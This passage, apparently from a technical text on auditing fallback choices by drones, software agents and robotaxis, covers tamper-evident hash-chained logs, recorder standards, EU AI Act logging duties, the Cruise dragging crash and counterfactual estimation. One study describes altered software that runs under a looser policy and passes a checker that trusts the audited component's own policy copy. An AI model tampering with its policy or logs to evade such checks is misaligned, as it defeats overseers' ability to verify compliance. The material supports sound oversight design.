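A log of actions alone would show only that the drone turned for base at 10:32:07 and landed at 10:38:17. An auditor couldn't tell from those two entries whether the drone's corrected policy allowed the return. The entries would fit any of the 96 combinations of diagnosis and conditions, out of 384, that have working motors and a usable return flight. The policy requires a return in 36 of these, accepts it as one of two choices in 16, and forbids it in 44. These are counts of combinations, not of flights, so they don't give the chance that a particular return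 was a violation.

If a log records that Zhang and Liu's document-editing agent restored version B, an auditor can identify a violation only if the log also records that version A was available and that B had failed its check.

A wrong stop can leave even less evidence, because the agent may take no further action. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to keep language-model agents running reliably, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) write that an agent looking for the cause of a technical fault can fail by stopping too early, without any visible abnormality. They consider conventional log analysis, which looks for abnormal patterns, inadequate for detecting failures specific to agents. A selection record makes an early stop visible by listing the options that were still open.

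### Keeping the record intact

If an agent stores its log with its working files, restoring an earlier version of everything also erases the log's record of the failed attempt. Zhang and Liu therefore keep the ledger of actions outside the state that a recovery restores. Their software permits three recovery attempts. If each rollback reset the count to zero, the agent could repeat the same recovery indefinitely. The survey drone's computer can restart in mid-flight, so its record needs storage that a restart does not clear.

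Someone may also alter the log later. A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of data, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \Vert e_i)$$

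Suppose a log has five entries and someone edits the third to hide that the landing pad was free. The third fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting it changes the fourth and fifth. A person who controls the whole log can recalculate all three, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. The drone should therefore regularly send its latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone else. Changing or removing earlier entries would then create a mismatch with what the drone sent.

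If the recorder overwrites its oldest entries to save space, it has to keep the fingerprint of the last entry it removed, because an auditor needs that fingerprint to check the first remaining entry.

### Who holds the expected policy

A hash chain shows whether anyone changed the entries after the system wrote them, but not whether the system was following the right policy when it wrote them. Zhang and Liu tested this in Study D, the last of their four studies.

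The study had six groups of three cases, and all three cases in a group started from identical data. In one, the policy required the agent to continue. In another, the evidence for every saved version had expired, so the agent had to stop. In the third, a saved version was still approved, but an earlier action might have had an effect outside the system, which ruled out every way of continuing. After a qualifying run of each case, the researchers ran all 18 twice. The software decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24.

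The researchers also checked that the decisions controlled what happened. One process made the decisions, and a separate process carried them out. The acting process carried out a continuing action only with a single-use permission, and it kept its own hash-chained log, so the checker did not have to rely on the deciding process's records. The acting process blocked all 84 simulated attempts to bypass it. As in the other three studies, the perfect scores show only that the software followed the researchers' own rules in cases they had built.

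In another comparison, more useful to an auditor, the researchers altered the software under inspection so that the system ran under a looser policy than its operator intended. The acting process then took an action the intended policy forbade and logged it accurately. The checker compared the log with a copy of the expected policy to decide whether the run was acceptable.

In one version of the test, the checker got that copy from the altered software. The copy had changed with everything else, so the record was consistent and the checker accepted the run. In the other, the trusted program that started the run had saved its own copy before the altered software existed. The tampering and the forbidden action were the same, but the checker found the mismatch and rejected the run. A later check of the stored files gave the same result.

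The independent copy did not prevent or undo the forbidden action. The result holds only if nobody tampered with the program that held the copy or with how that program started the acting process. Although this is a single constructed comparison, it shows that an auditor can't establish compliance from a log's internal consistency.

The "policy 7" entry in the survey drone's record comes from the component under audit, so the auditor can't rely on it alone. The operator should keep the approved policy file elsewhere, and the auditor should compare its fingerprint with the one in the record. If the operator's conduct is in question, an outside party should have received a copy before the flight. Even with a separate policy layer like the one Qin and colleagues propose in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the auditor needs a copy that neither the agent nor that layer can change.

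### What existing recorders capture

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an *ethical black box*. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The draft has fields for motor commands and positions, battery level, sensor readings, camera pictures, sound and spoken commands. Another field records the robot's decision, with a four-digit code and an optional reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the reason is "obstacle detected".

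That entry doesn't show whether the robot could have stopped or turned right, because the draft has no field for the options considered. The decision field is also optional, so a recorder can comply without storing any decisions. Manufacturers may define additional fields for the missing information, but their formats could differ.

The draft suggests saving movement data every 2 seconds and camera pictures every 10 seconds, or less often. These intervals are enough to reconstruct the path of a slow indoor robot. But a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres between pictures, and the stored picture may not be the one its selector used. To let an auditor check a choice, the recorder should save the selector's inputs whenever the selector runs.

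The draft protects records less well than a hash chain would. Each record has a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function, which can reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately edits a record can calculate a new checksum. The checksums also don't link one record to the next.

UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require driverless vehicles to carry a recorder, called a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD). The rules also require audited safety management and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved them on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will become binding after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than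 a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes the recorder as a series of time-stamped flags that show whether the automated system was driving, whether it asked a person to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre and moved to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, also lists fallback responses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for. The recorder also stores the vehicle's movement and sensor information around triggering events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible working group agreed a proposal to require pictures from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after it.

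These data are more useful for reconstructing a crash than for auditing a choice. Suppose a car with a failing sensor stops in its lane although the hard shoulder is free, and a truck hits it 40 seconds later. The pictures from the last 7 seconds before the crash show a stationary car. The flag shows when the fallback began, but none of the events that TRL and GlobalAutoRegs list would show that the car had evaluated and ruled out stopping on the shoulder.

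Software agents usually leave *traces*, timed records of each request to a model and each use of a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardizes such records, has conventions for language-model agents. As of late 2025, these included standard fields for the model, its settings, the random seed, the tools called and the type of any error. Developers could also choose to store the messages, the tools' results and the list of tools offered to the model. That list is the nearest equivalent to a record of the options considered, but it doesn't show whether the policy allowed the use of each tool or whether the tool was working.

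The table compares the three. The middle column is based on the descriptions by TRL and GlobalAutoRegs.

| Field | Ethical black box draft | Vehicle recorder | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Only as the optional reason for a decision | Events such as leaving the design conditions | Type of error |
| Inputs | Optional, at set intervals | Around triggering events | Messages and tool results, if the developer stores them |
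| Diagnoses and probabilities | No field | None listed | No field |
| Options considered | No field | None listed | Tools on offer, if the developer stores them |
| Options rejected, and why | No field | None listed | No field |
| Action taken | Motor data and decision code, both optional | Fallback responses and emergency manoeuvres | Tool calls |

An operator who relies on any of these recorders therefore has to add the diagnosis and the rejected options, preferably in a format agreed with the auditor beforehand.

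### Legal duties on logs and backup plans

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't list the fields to record, so it doesn't specifically require a company to log rejected options. But a company that leaves them out could find it hard to show how its log helps to identify risky choices.

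Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. An operator that reviews its selector once a year would need to keep its logs longer than the Act's minimum. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and says they can achieve this with "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" makes such plans an accepted method but not a requirement. The article has no rule for choosing between several backup plans, so the designers have to write one.

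These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves the technical requirements for road vehicles and many aircraft largely to the laws of those sectors, so an auditor of a car or a drone should start with those laws.

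For the approval of automated driving systems in cars, an EU regulation on EUR-Lex refers to an older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. Regulation 157 has its own recorder requirements, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden's representative asked whether the UN planned to align them with the newer ones. Until that is settled, an auditor should check which regulation a car was approved under before deciding that data are missing.

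### What recording costs

Selection records take up little space compared with pictures. The drone's entire record in the table above has fewer than 2,000 characters, while one camera picture in the ethical black box draft's example occupies 307,200. Saving a picture every 10 seconds produces about 111 million characters an hour. Almost any drone would have room to add the one picture of the pad that the selector used to the record.

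Limited storage is a greater problem when a recorder overwrites old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. The drone's return flight took more than six minutes, so a 30-second recorder would have overwritten the record of the choice before the drone landed. Selection records need storage that routine sensor data can't overwrite.

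When an agent uses a language model, its software sends the whole conversation with every request, so saving each request in full stores the same text many times. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 characters, saving the full conversation at every step takes 420,000 characters. Saving each message once, with a list of the messages that each request contained, takes little more than 40,000.

Privacy limits what an operator should keep, even when storage is cheap. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists privacy among the open questions for the ethical black box, along with which data to record, how often and over what period. A survey drone photographs people in the fields below, and a social robot can record conversations in someone's home. Even timestamps can be sensitive, since they show when a person was driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft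 guidance under which the vehicle would display when automated driving was switched on and off, with access to the exact times restricted.

A hash chain makes privacy harder to manage, because deleting a picture from an entry breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the encrypted picture separately and putting only its hash in the entry. It can then delete the picture when the law or its own policy requires, without breaking the chain. Once the picture is deleted, an auditor can no longer check whether the pad looked free, so the operator should finish its review before the deletion date.

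Recording can also delay the response. If the drone is flying at 10 metres per second and has to spend 0.3 seconds saving its record before it acts, it travels 3 metres before responding. This is harmless on the way to a landing pad but could matter just above the ground. Zhang and Liu did not measure how much delay their logging adds.

Winfield and colleagues require data to flow only from the robot to the black box, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's operation. They acknowledge that this conflicts with another use they had in mind, because a robot that explains its actions to people would have to read its own recorder. If the robot never waits for the recorder, the most important entry can also be lost when the power fails just after a choice. As a compromise, the drone could save the short entry and fingerprints of the pictures before starting the plan, and copy the pictures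 themselves afterward.

The drone also needs a limit on how long it waits for the recorder to respond. The policy should specify, for each action, what happens when that limit passes. An emergency landing should go ahead without a record, and the drone should log the gap as soon as it can. An agent about to make a payment can usually wait until the recorder works again.

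## Reviewing recorded choices

With a complete selection record, a reviewer can examine a single choice in four steps: rebuild the timeline, replay the selector, test the choice against the policy, and simulate the options the system rejected. If possible, the person who tests the choice against the policy should not know how the event ended, because knowing that it ended in a crash can make a reasonable choice look careless.

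### Reviewing one choice

The timeline should combine the selection record with evidence from outside the selector, such as raw sensor data, the operator's messages and photographs of the scene. These sources often use different clocks, so their timestamps can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the survey drone turned for base at 10:32:07, and the operator's computer recorded sending a message at 10:32:05 that closed part of the approved area. The drone would seem to have ignored the message, but if the operator's clock was four seconds slow, the message was sent at 10:32:09, after the drone had turned.

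Next, the reviewer replays the choice by running the recorded version of the selector on the recorded inputs. In the jamming example from the previous section, a random draw sent the drone back to base. A replay with the recorded seed should pick the same plan. In 1,000 replays, each with a different new seed, the selector should pick the return plan about 300 times, because its recorded selection probability is 0.30. A count well outside 270 to 330 would suggest this probability is wrong. If the replay with the original seed picks a different plan, the record is incomplete, someone has altered it, or the reviewer is running different software. The reviewer has to find out which before going on, because the remaining steps use the same inputs.

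A reviewer may be unable to replay a language model's choice exactly, for instance because the supplier has withdrawn the version that made it. The reviewer also needs the exact text the model received. Wang and colleagues note that many agent programs keep only the latest part of a long conversation, which can remove important early instructions. If the program removed the fallback policy, the model could not have followed it, and a reviewer who replayed the whole conversation would miss this.

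The third step, testing the choice against the policy, should use only what the system could have known at the time. Shrobe and Doyle (2001), in *Active Trust Management for Autonomous Adaptive Survivable Systems*, illustrate why with an invented computer network. When one computer crashes, the system has to move its critical work elsewhere. Another computer, Harding, has the most spare capacity but has behaved oddly since someone tried to guess its passwords. The system moves the work to Harding, and this turns out well because the intruders were only using Harding to share pirated software and could not interfere with the work.

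In a second version, the network protects an embassy during international tension. Some of the attacks on Harding could have given an intruder full control, and Harding has been exchanging occasional messages with an unknown computer. Shrobe and Doyle conclude that the system should use a different computer in this case, even a much more overloaded one. That conclusion would hold even if an inspection later found that no intruder had gained full control. Their defence of the choice in the first version is weaker, because it relies partly on facts about the intruders that the system did not have when it chose.

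"What the system could have known" can also mean either the information the selector received or all the evidence available in the system, and the reviewer should check both. If the selector received a wrong diagnosis and followed the policy correctly, but the system's own sensor data showed that the diagnosis was wrong, the error occurred elsewhere in the system, not in the selector.

In the last step, the reviewer starts a simulator from the state recorded at the moment of choice and runs each option, beginning with the plan the system chose. If the simulator can't reproduce what happened under that plan, its predictions for the other plans deserve little trust. The simulator should also use a different model from the selector's, for the same reason that the early tests of Livingstone were limited.

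Suppose the drone's receiver broke, the drone diverted to the landing pad as the policy required, and a gust tipped it over. The reviewer simulates each plan 1,000 times with winds that fit the forecast. Diverting damages the drone in 12 runs and returning damages it in 30. With the gust that struck, diverting damages it in 700 of 1,000 runs, which explains the accident. Only the runs based on the forecast are relevant to judging the choice, and they support it.

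These steps let the reviewer separate several causes that can all end in the same damaged drone.

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choice | The policy did not allow the plan, even given the drone's own diagnosis | The drone lands in a field although it knows the receiver is broken and the pad is usable | The selector |
| Bad diagnosis | The policy allowed the plan for the diagnosed fault but not for the real one | The drone mistakes a broken receiver for jamming and continues on its camera | The sensors or the model |
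| Missing option | Every available plan was poor, and a feasible plan that nobody wrote would have done better | The drone lands beside a road because it has no plan for moving to clearer ground nearby | The list of fallback plans |
| Bad policy | The policy required a plan that usually fails in this situation, although a better one was on the list | The policy sends drones to the pad in winds too strong for its small surface | The policy |
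| Bad luck | The diagnosis and the choice were right, and the plan usually works | A gust tips the drone over on the pad | Nothing, on this evidence |

An accident can have more than one of these causes. The drone may also have chosen correctly and then failed to carry out the plan, which the timeline should show.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of the technical detail blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines scattered through them in *Anatomy of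 a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of the taxi |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
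| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

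The choice to audit is the one the taxi made after it hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software could either move the taxi out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on factors such as what the taxi had hit, where the impact was on the taxi and how severe the collision seemed.

The software had lost track of the pedestrian by then, but Exponent found that this classification error did not affect the choice, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. The location of the impact did affect the choice. The software worked out that location from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before contact. The taxi's laser sensors could detect only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up and out towards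 the next lane, so the software placed her at the taxi's side instead of in front of it. The rule for a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even after this wrong diagnosis. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software determined that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Together, these findings suggest that correcting either error could have kept the taxi still.

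The answers to the five audit questions are:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was the trigger real? | Yes. The taxi had been in a collision and detected it |
| Was the diagnosis right? | No. The software identified a side impact and did not recognize that a person was under the taxi |
| Was the choice allowed? | Yes for the side impact that the software diagnosed, but not for the frontal impact that occurred |
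| Did the system carry out the choice? | In part. It started the manoeuvre, but a check for faults stopped it |
| Did the choice work? | No. It dragged an injured person along the road |

The first failure was therefore in the diagnosis. Exponent found no faulty hardware or software malfunction, so a reviewer who looked only for broken parts would have missed this failure.

This verdict does not depend on hindsight, because the taxi's own data contradicted the diagnosis. The software had just braked for something in front of the taxi, and the wheel that ran over the pedestrian had activated the anti-lock brakes. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Even the check that finally stopped the taxi treated the effect of her body on the wheels as a loss of driving capability.

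In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the policy was also at fault because, after colliding with a pedestrian, the taxi should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. The taxi did request help, but it started to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the remote staff connected while it was already pulling over. Waiting a few seconds could have given them time to intervene.

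A simple calculation supports his argument. If moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone answers, waiting is better whenever the probability that a person is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The taxi had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then hit something that its software treated as a possible person, so an estimate below 0.1% would have been unreasonable. Waiting would have been right even if a side impact had been the most likely explanation.

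Koopman notes that San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes, and he suggests that this pressure may explain the rule to move out of traffic. The published investigation gives only one reason, the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this industry term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the option with the lowest risk.

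In its recall report, Cruise states that a software update would have kept the taxi stationary in the same collision. This is evidence about the rejected option, although it comes from the company that wrote the update. It doesn't show how the updated software behaves after a minor bump on a busy road, where staying put creates a different danger. Cruise also spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations to learn when the problem could recur.

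Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is a separate question, and the answer depends on the standard of comparison. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had ordered braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It ordered braking about half a second later. Exponent still concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman objects that the report keeps switching its standard between a highly capable robot, an immature one and a human driver. A reviewer can prevent this by choosing the standard before starting.

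### What the first evidence left out

The evidence available that night shows why a timeline needs several sources. The taxi sent remote staff a three-second video and then a 14-second one. Neither showed the pullover, so anyone who relied on the 14-second video would not have known that there was a second choice to audit. At 12:16 a.m., staff drafted a statement for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

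Better evidence already existed. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until the rest of the taxi's data had uploaded at 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's technical data that the taxi had moved, and told his colleagues at 3:45.

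More than 100 Cruise employees had received this information by the time the company briefed regulators later that day. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, omitted the dragging until November.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). An operator's own review can be detailed and useful, as Exponent's was, but outsiders need the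 original records to check it.

### "Why this plan and not that one?"

A reviewer reading a selection record usually wants to know why the system rejected a particular alternative. If the agent's plans and conditions are ordinary program code, software can often determine the reason from a *trace*, a record of events during the program's run.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, adapted methods for debugging agent programs so that a robot's users could ask why it acted as it did. Their system answers these questions from a recorded trace of the agent program's execution. They built it for Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, and extended the method to cover how the agent determines which plans apply.

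If someone asks why the survey drone turned towards the landing pad, a program of this kind can work backwards through the trace. The turn was part of the plan to divert, which the selector picked because the drone believed that its receiver was broken and the pad was usable. The belief about the pad came from a picture taken eight seconds earlier and the drone's estimates of battery and navigation. The complete answer soon becomes long, and much of it may not interest the person who asked.

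A question such as "Why did it divert instead of landing?" has a shorter answer, because the program only has to report where the two plans differ. It can check in order whether landing was on the list, whether its applicability conditions held, whether the policy permitted it, and whether the selector ranked another plan higher. It then reports the first check that landing failed. For example, it might report that there was a road below or, if the ground was clear, that the policy requires the drone to divert whenever the pad is usable. It can omit the facts about the battery and navigation because they don't distinguish the two plans.

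Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extended an earlier method to answer questions of this form and found that the answers were significantly shorter. In a study with human participants, he found some evidence that people preferred these answers and that the answers increased trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse.

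Designers therefore can't assume that more explanation helps users. These results matter less for an audit, because people can trust a system more without its choices being any better. A trace is useful to an auditor because it records the conditions the program tested, whereas a language model's stated reasons may omit what influenced it. But an explanation based on a trace is only as accurate as the beliefs in the trace. The Cruise taxi could have explained truthfully that it pulled over because it had detected a side impact, even though that detection was wrong.

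A reviewer cannot answer some questions from a trace of past events alone. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects questions that people would want to ask a robot. Participants asked less often about how the robot would handle difficult situations and ensure it behaved correctly, but ranked these questions as the most important. To answer "What would the drone have done if the pad had been occupied?", the reviewer has to set the pad's status to occupied in the input and replay the selector.

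### Patterns across many events

A review of one event can reveal an error but not how common it is. To find that out, the reviewer needs many records, including those from flights on which nothing seemed to happen.

Reviewers can count false triggers fairly easily from the selection records, but a missed trigger leaves no record because the selector never ran. Suppose the survey drones make 10,000 flights and their selectors run on 200 of them. Inspections confirm a real fault on 150 of those and find none on the other 50. To look for missed faults, the reviewer inspects the raw data from 500 of the other 9,800 flights, chosen at random, and finds two. This suggests about 39 missed faults in all, so the drones detected around 79% of the faults. But because the sample contained only two missed faults, the true total could plausibly be from 5 to 140, and the detection rate from 52% to 97%.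 Narrowing these ranges requires inspecting a larger sample of the other 9,800 flights.

The reviewer should then count how often the selector chose each option in each situation, because overall rates can change even when the selector has not. Suppose drones with a navigation fault land at once in 5% of daytime events and 30% of events at dusk. If 20% of events happen at dusk, the overall landing rate is 10%. If the operator schedules more evening flights and the share at dusk rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 15%, although the rates for daytime and dusk are unchanged.

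An update can also change the selector's choices unintentionally. Comparing flights before and after the update is a slow way to find out. If the drones landed in 60 of 200 dusk events before the update and 70 of 200 after it, the rate rose from 30% to 35%. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about 4.7 points, so the increase could easily be random.

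Replay shows more clearly how an update changed the selector's choices. The reviewer runs the old and new versions on the same 200 recorded situations and examines every choice that differs. If the selector is deterministic, none of these differences can be due to chance. If the update also changed the diagnosis software, the replay should start from the raw sensor data, because starting from the old diagnoses would bypass that change.

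Some choices will never come up often. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary of its closed investigation into Cruise, covers 2,759 reports that the company identified as relevant. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. Five collisions are too few to estimate how reliably Cruise's taxis chose the right response after hitting someone, however many miles they drove. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations.

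### Estimating how the other option would have done

Where there are enough events, records can also show which option works better, provided that the selector sometimes chooses differently in comparable situations. Suppose another operator's policy allows its drones either to return or to land when a certain fault occurs. The selector picks at random, returning with probability 0.9 and landing with probability 0.1. After 1,000 comparable events, the records show:

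| Option | Probability | Times chosen | Failures | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.9 | 900 | 45 | 5% | 0.7 points |
| Land | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1.4 points |

*Inverse propensity weighting* estimates what would have happened if the drones had used the same option in all 1,000 events. It divides each recorded failure by the probability of the option that the selector chose. A drone had one chance in ten of landing, so each landing stands for ten events, and the two failed landings count as 20 failures in 1,000. The 45 failed returns count as 50. In general, if there are $n$ events, the estimated failure rate of option $a$ is

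$$\hat{R}_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, A_i = a} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the option chosen in event $i$, $p_i$ is the probability with which the selector chose it, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it worked.

Landing looks better, but the evidence is inconclusive. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the 95% range runs from just below zero to about 6 points. One more failed landing would have raised the estimate for landing from 2% to 3%. If the operator collected 4,000 events and the rates stayed the same, the standard error would halve and the difference would be clear.

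In this example, dividing each plan's failures by the number of times the selector chose it gives the same rates, because the probabilities never change. The weights are necessary when the selector's probabilities depend on the situation. Suppose half of another 1,000 events happen in calm weather and half in strong wind, and the selector chooses landing more often in strong wind.

| Weather | Option | Probability | Times chosen | Failures | Failures after weighting |
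|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Return | 0.9 | 450 | 18 | 20 |
| Calm | Land | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Windy | Return | 0.5 | 250 | 30 | 60 |
| Windy | Land | 0.5 | 250 | 25 | 50 |

Landing had a failure rate two percentage points lower than returning in each kind of weather. Its unweighted failure rate is higher, at 8.7% (26 of 300 landings) compared with 6.9% (48 of 700 returns), because most of the landings took place in wind, when both options fail more often. After weighting, the failure rate is 6% for landing and 8% for returning.

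An auditor can use the same records to evaluate a selection rule that the operator has never tried. A rule that returned in calm weather and landed in wind would have an estimated 20 + 50 = 70 failures in 1,000 events, or 7%. The existing selector had 74 failures, and always landing would have an estimated 60.

These estimates require accurate selection probabilities and a selector that chooses using only recorded facts. If the drones also landed more often when an unrecorded fault was shaking the motors, the estimates would wrongly attribute some failures caused by the fault to the choice to land. The method also weights all failures equally, so a failed return that scratches a drone counts as much as a failed landing that injures someone. When the consequences differ this much, the reviewer should replace $Y_i$ with a measure of harm.

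Rare options make the estimates unstable. If the selector chose an option with a probability of only 0.01, it would choose that option about ten times in 1,000 events, and each failure would raise that option's estimated failure rate by 10 percentage points.

### When the selector never varies

If a selector always chooses to return in a given situation, its records provide no evidence about landing there. After 1,000 events, the reviewer might know that returning failed 50 times, but landing would have a selection probability of zero and no recorded outcomes to weight. More flights would make the estimate for returning more precise, but the reviewer would still have no estimate for landing to compare it with.

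Records from other situations don't show how the unchosen plan would have turned out. If a priority list makes drones land only when the battery is too low to return, the drones that land are already in more trouble than the ones that return. At best, the reviewer can compare flights just above and just below the limit. If the rule requires 8 minutes of energy for a return, a drone with 8.1 minutes and one with 7.9 are in almost the same position but follow different plans. Comparing many such pairs can be informative, but only about flights close to the limit.

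An operator can solve the problem by deliberately varying the selector's choices. The survey drone already does this under jamming, when its policy accepts both continuing and returning. Language models sometimes vary their choices without anyone planning it, and the reviewer can use that variation too, by estimating the selection probabilities through replay.

Deliberate variation is unacceptable when it would make the system break its policy. The survey drone must divert when its receiver is broken and a pad is usable, so landing it in a field one time in ten to collect data would violate the policy each time. An operator also should not vary a choice when there is already good reason to think that one option could seriously hurt someone. No company could justify having its taxis pull over after a random one in ten pedestrian collisions to measure how much worse that is than staying still.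 The people at risk would not have agreed to take part, and their injuries could be permanent.

For such choices, evidence about rejected options has to come from simulation or tests with dummies on a closed track. The operator can also run a second selector alongside the first during normal service and record what it would have chosen, without letting it control the vehicle. This shows where the two selectors disagree, but not which is right. Where random variation is acceptable, the operator should still set a limit on harm in advance and stop varying the choice if one option reaches it.
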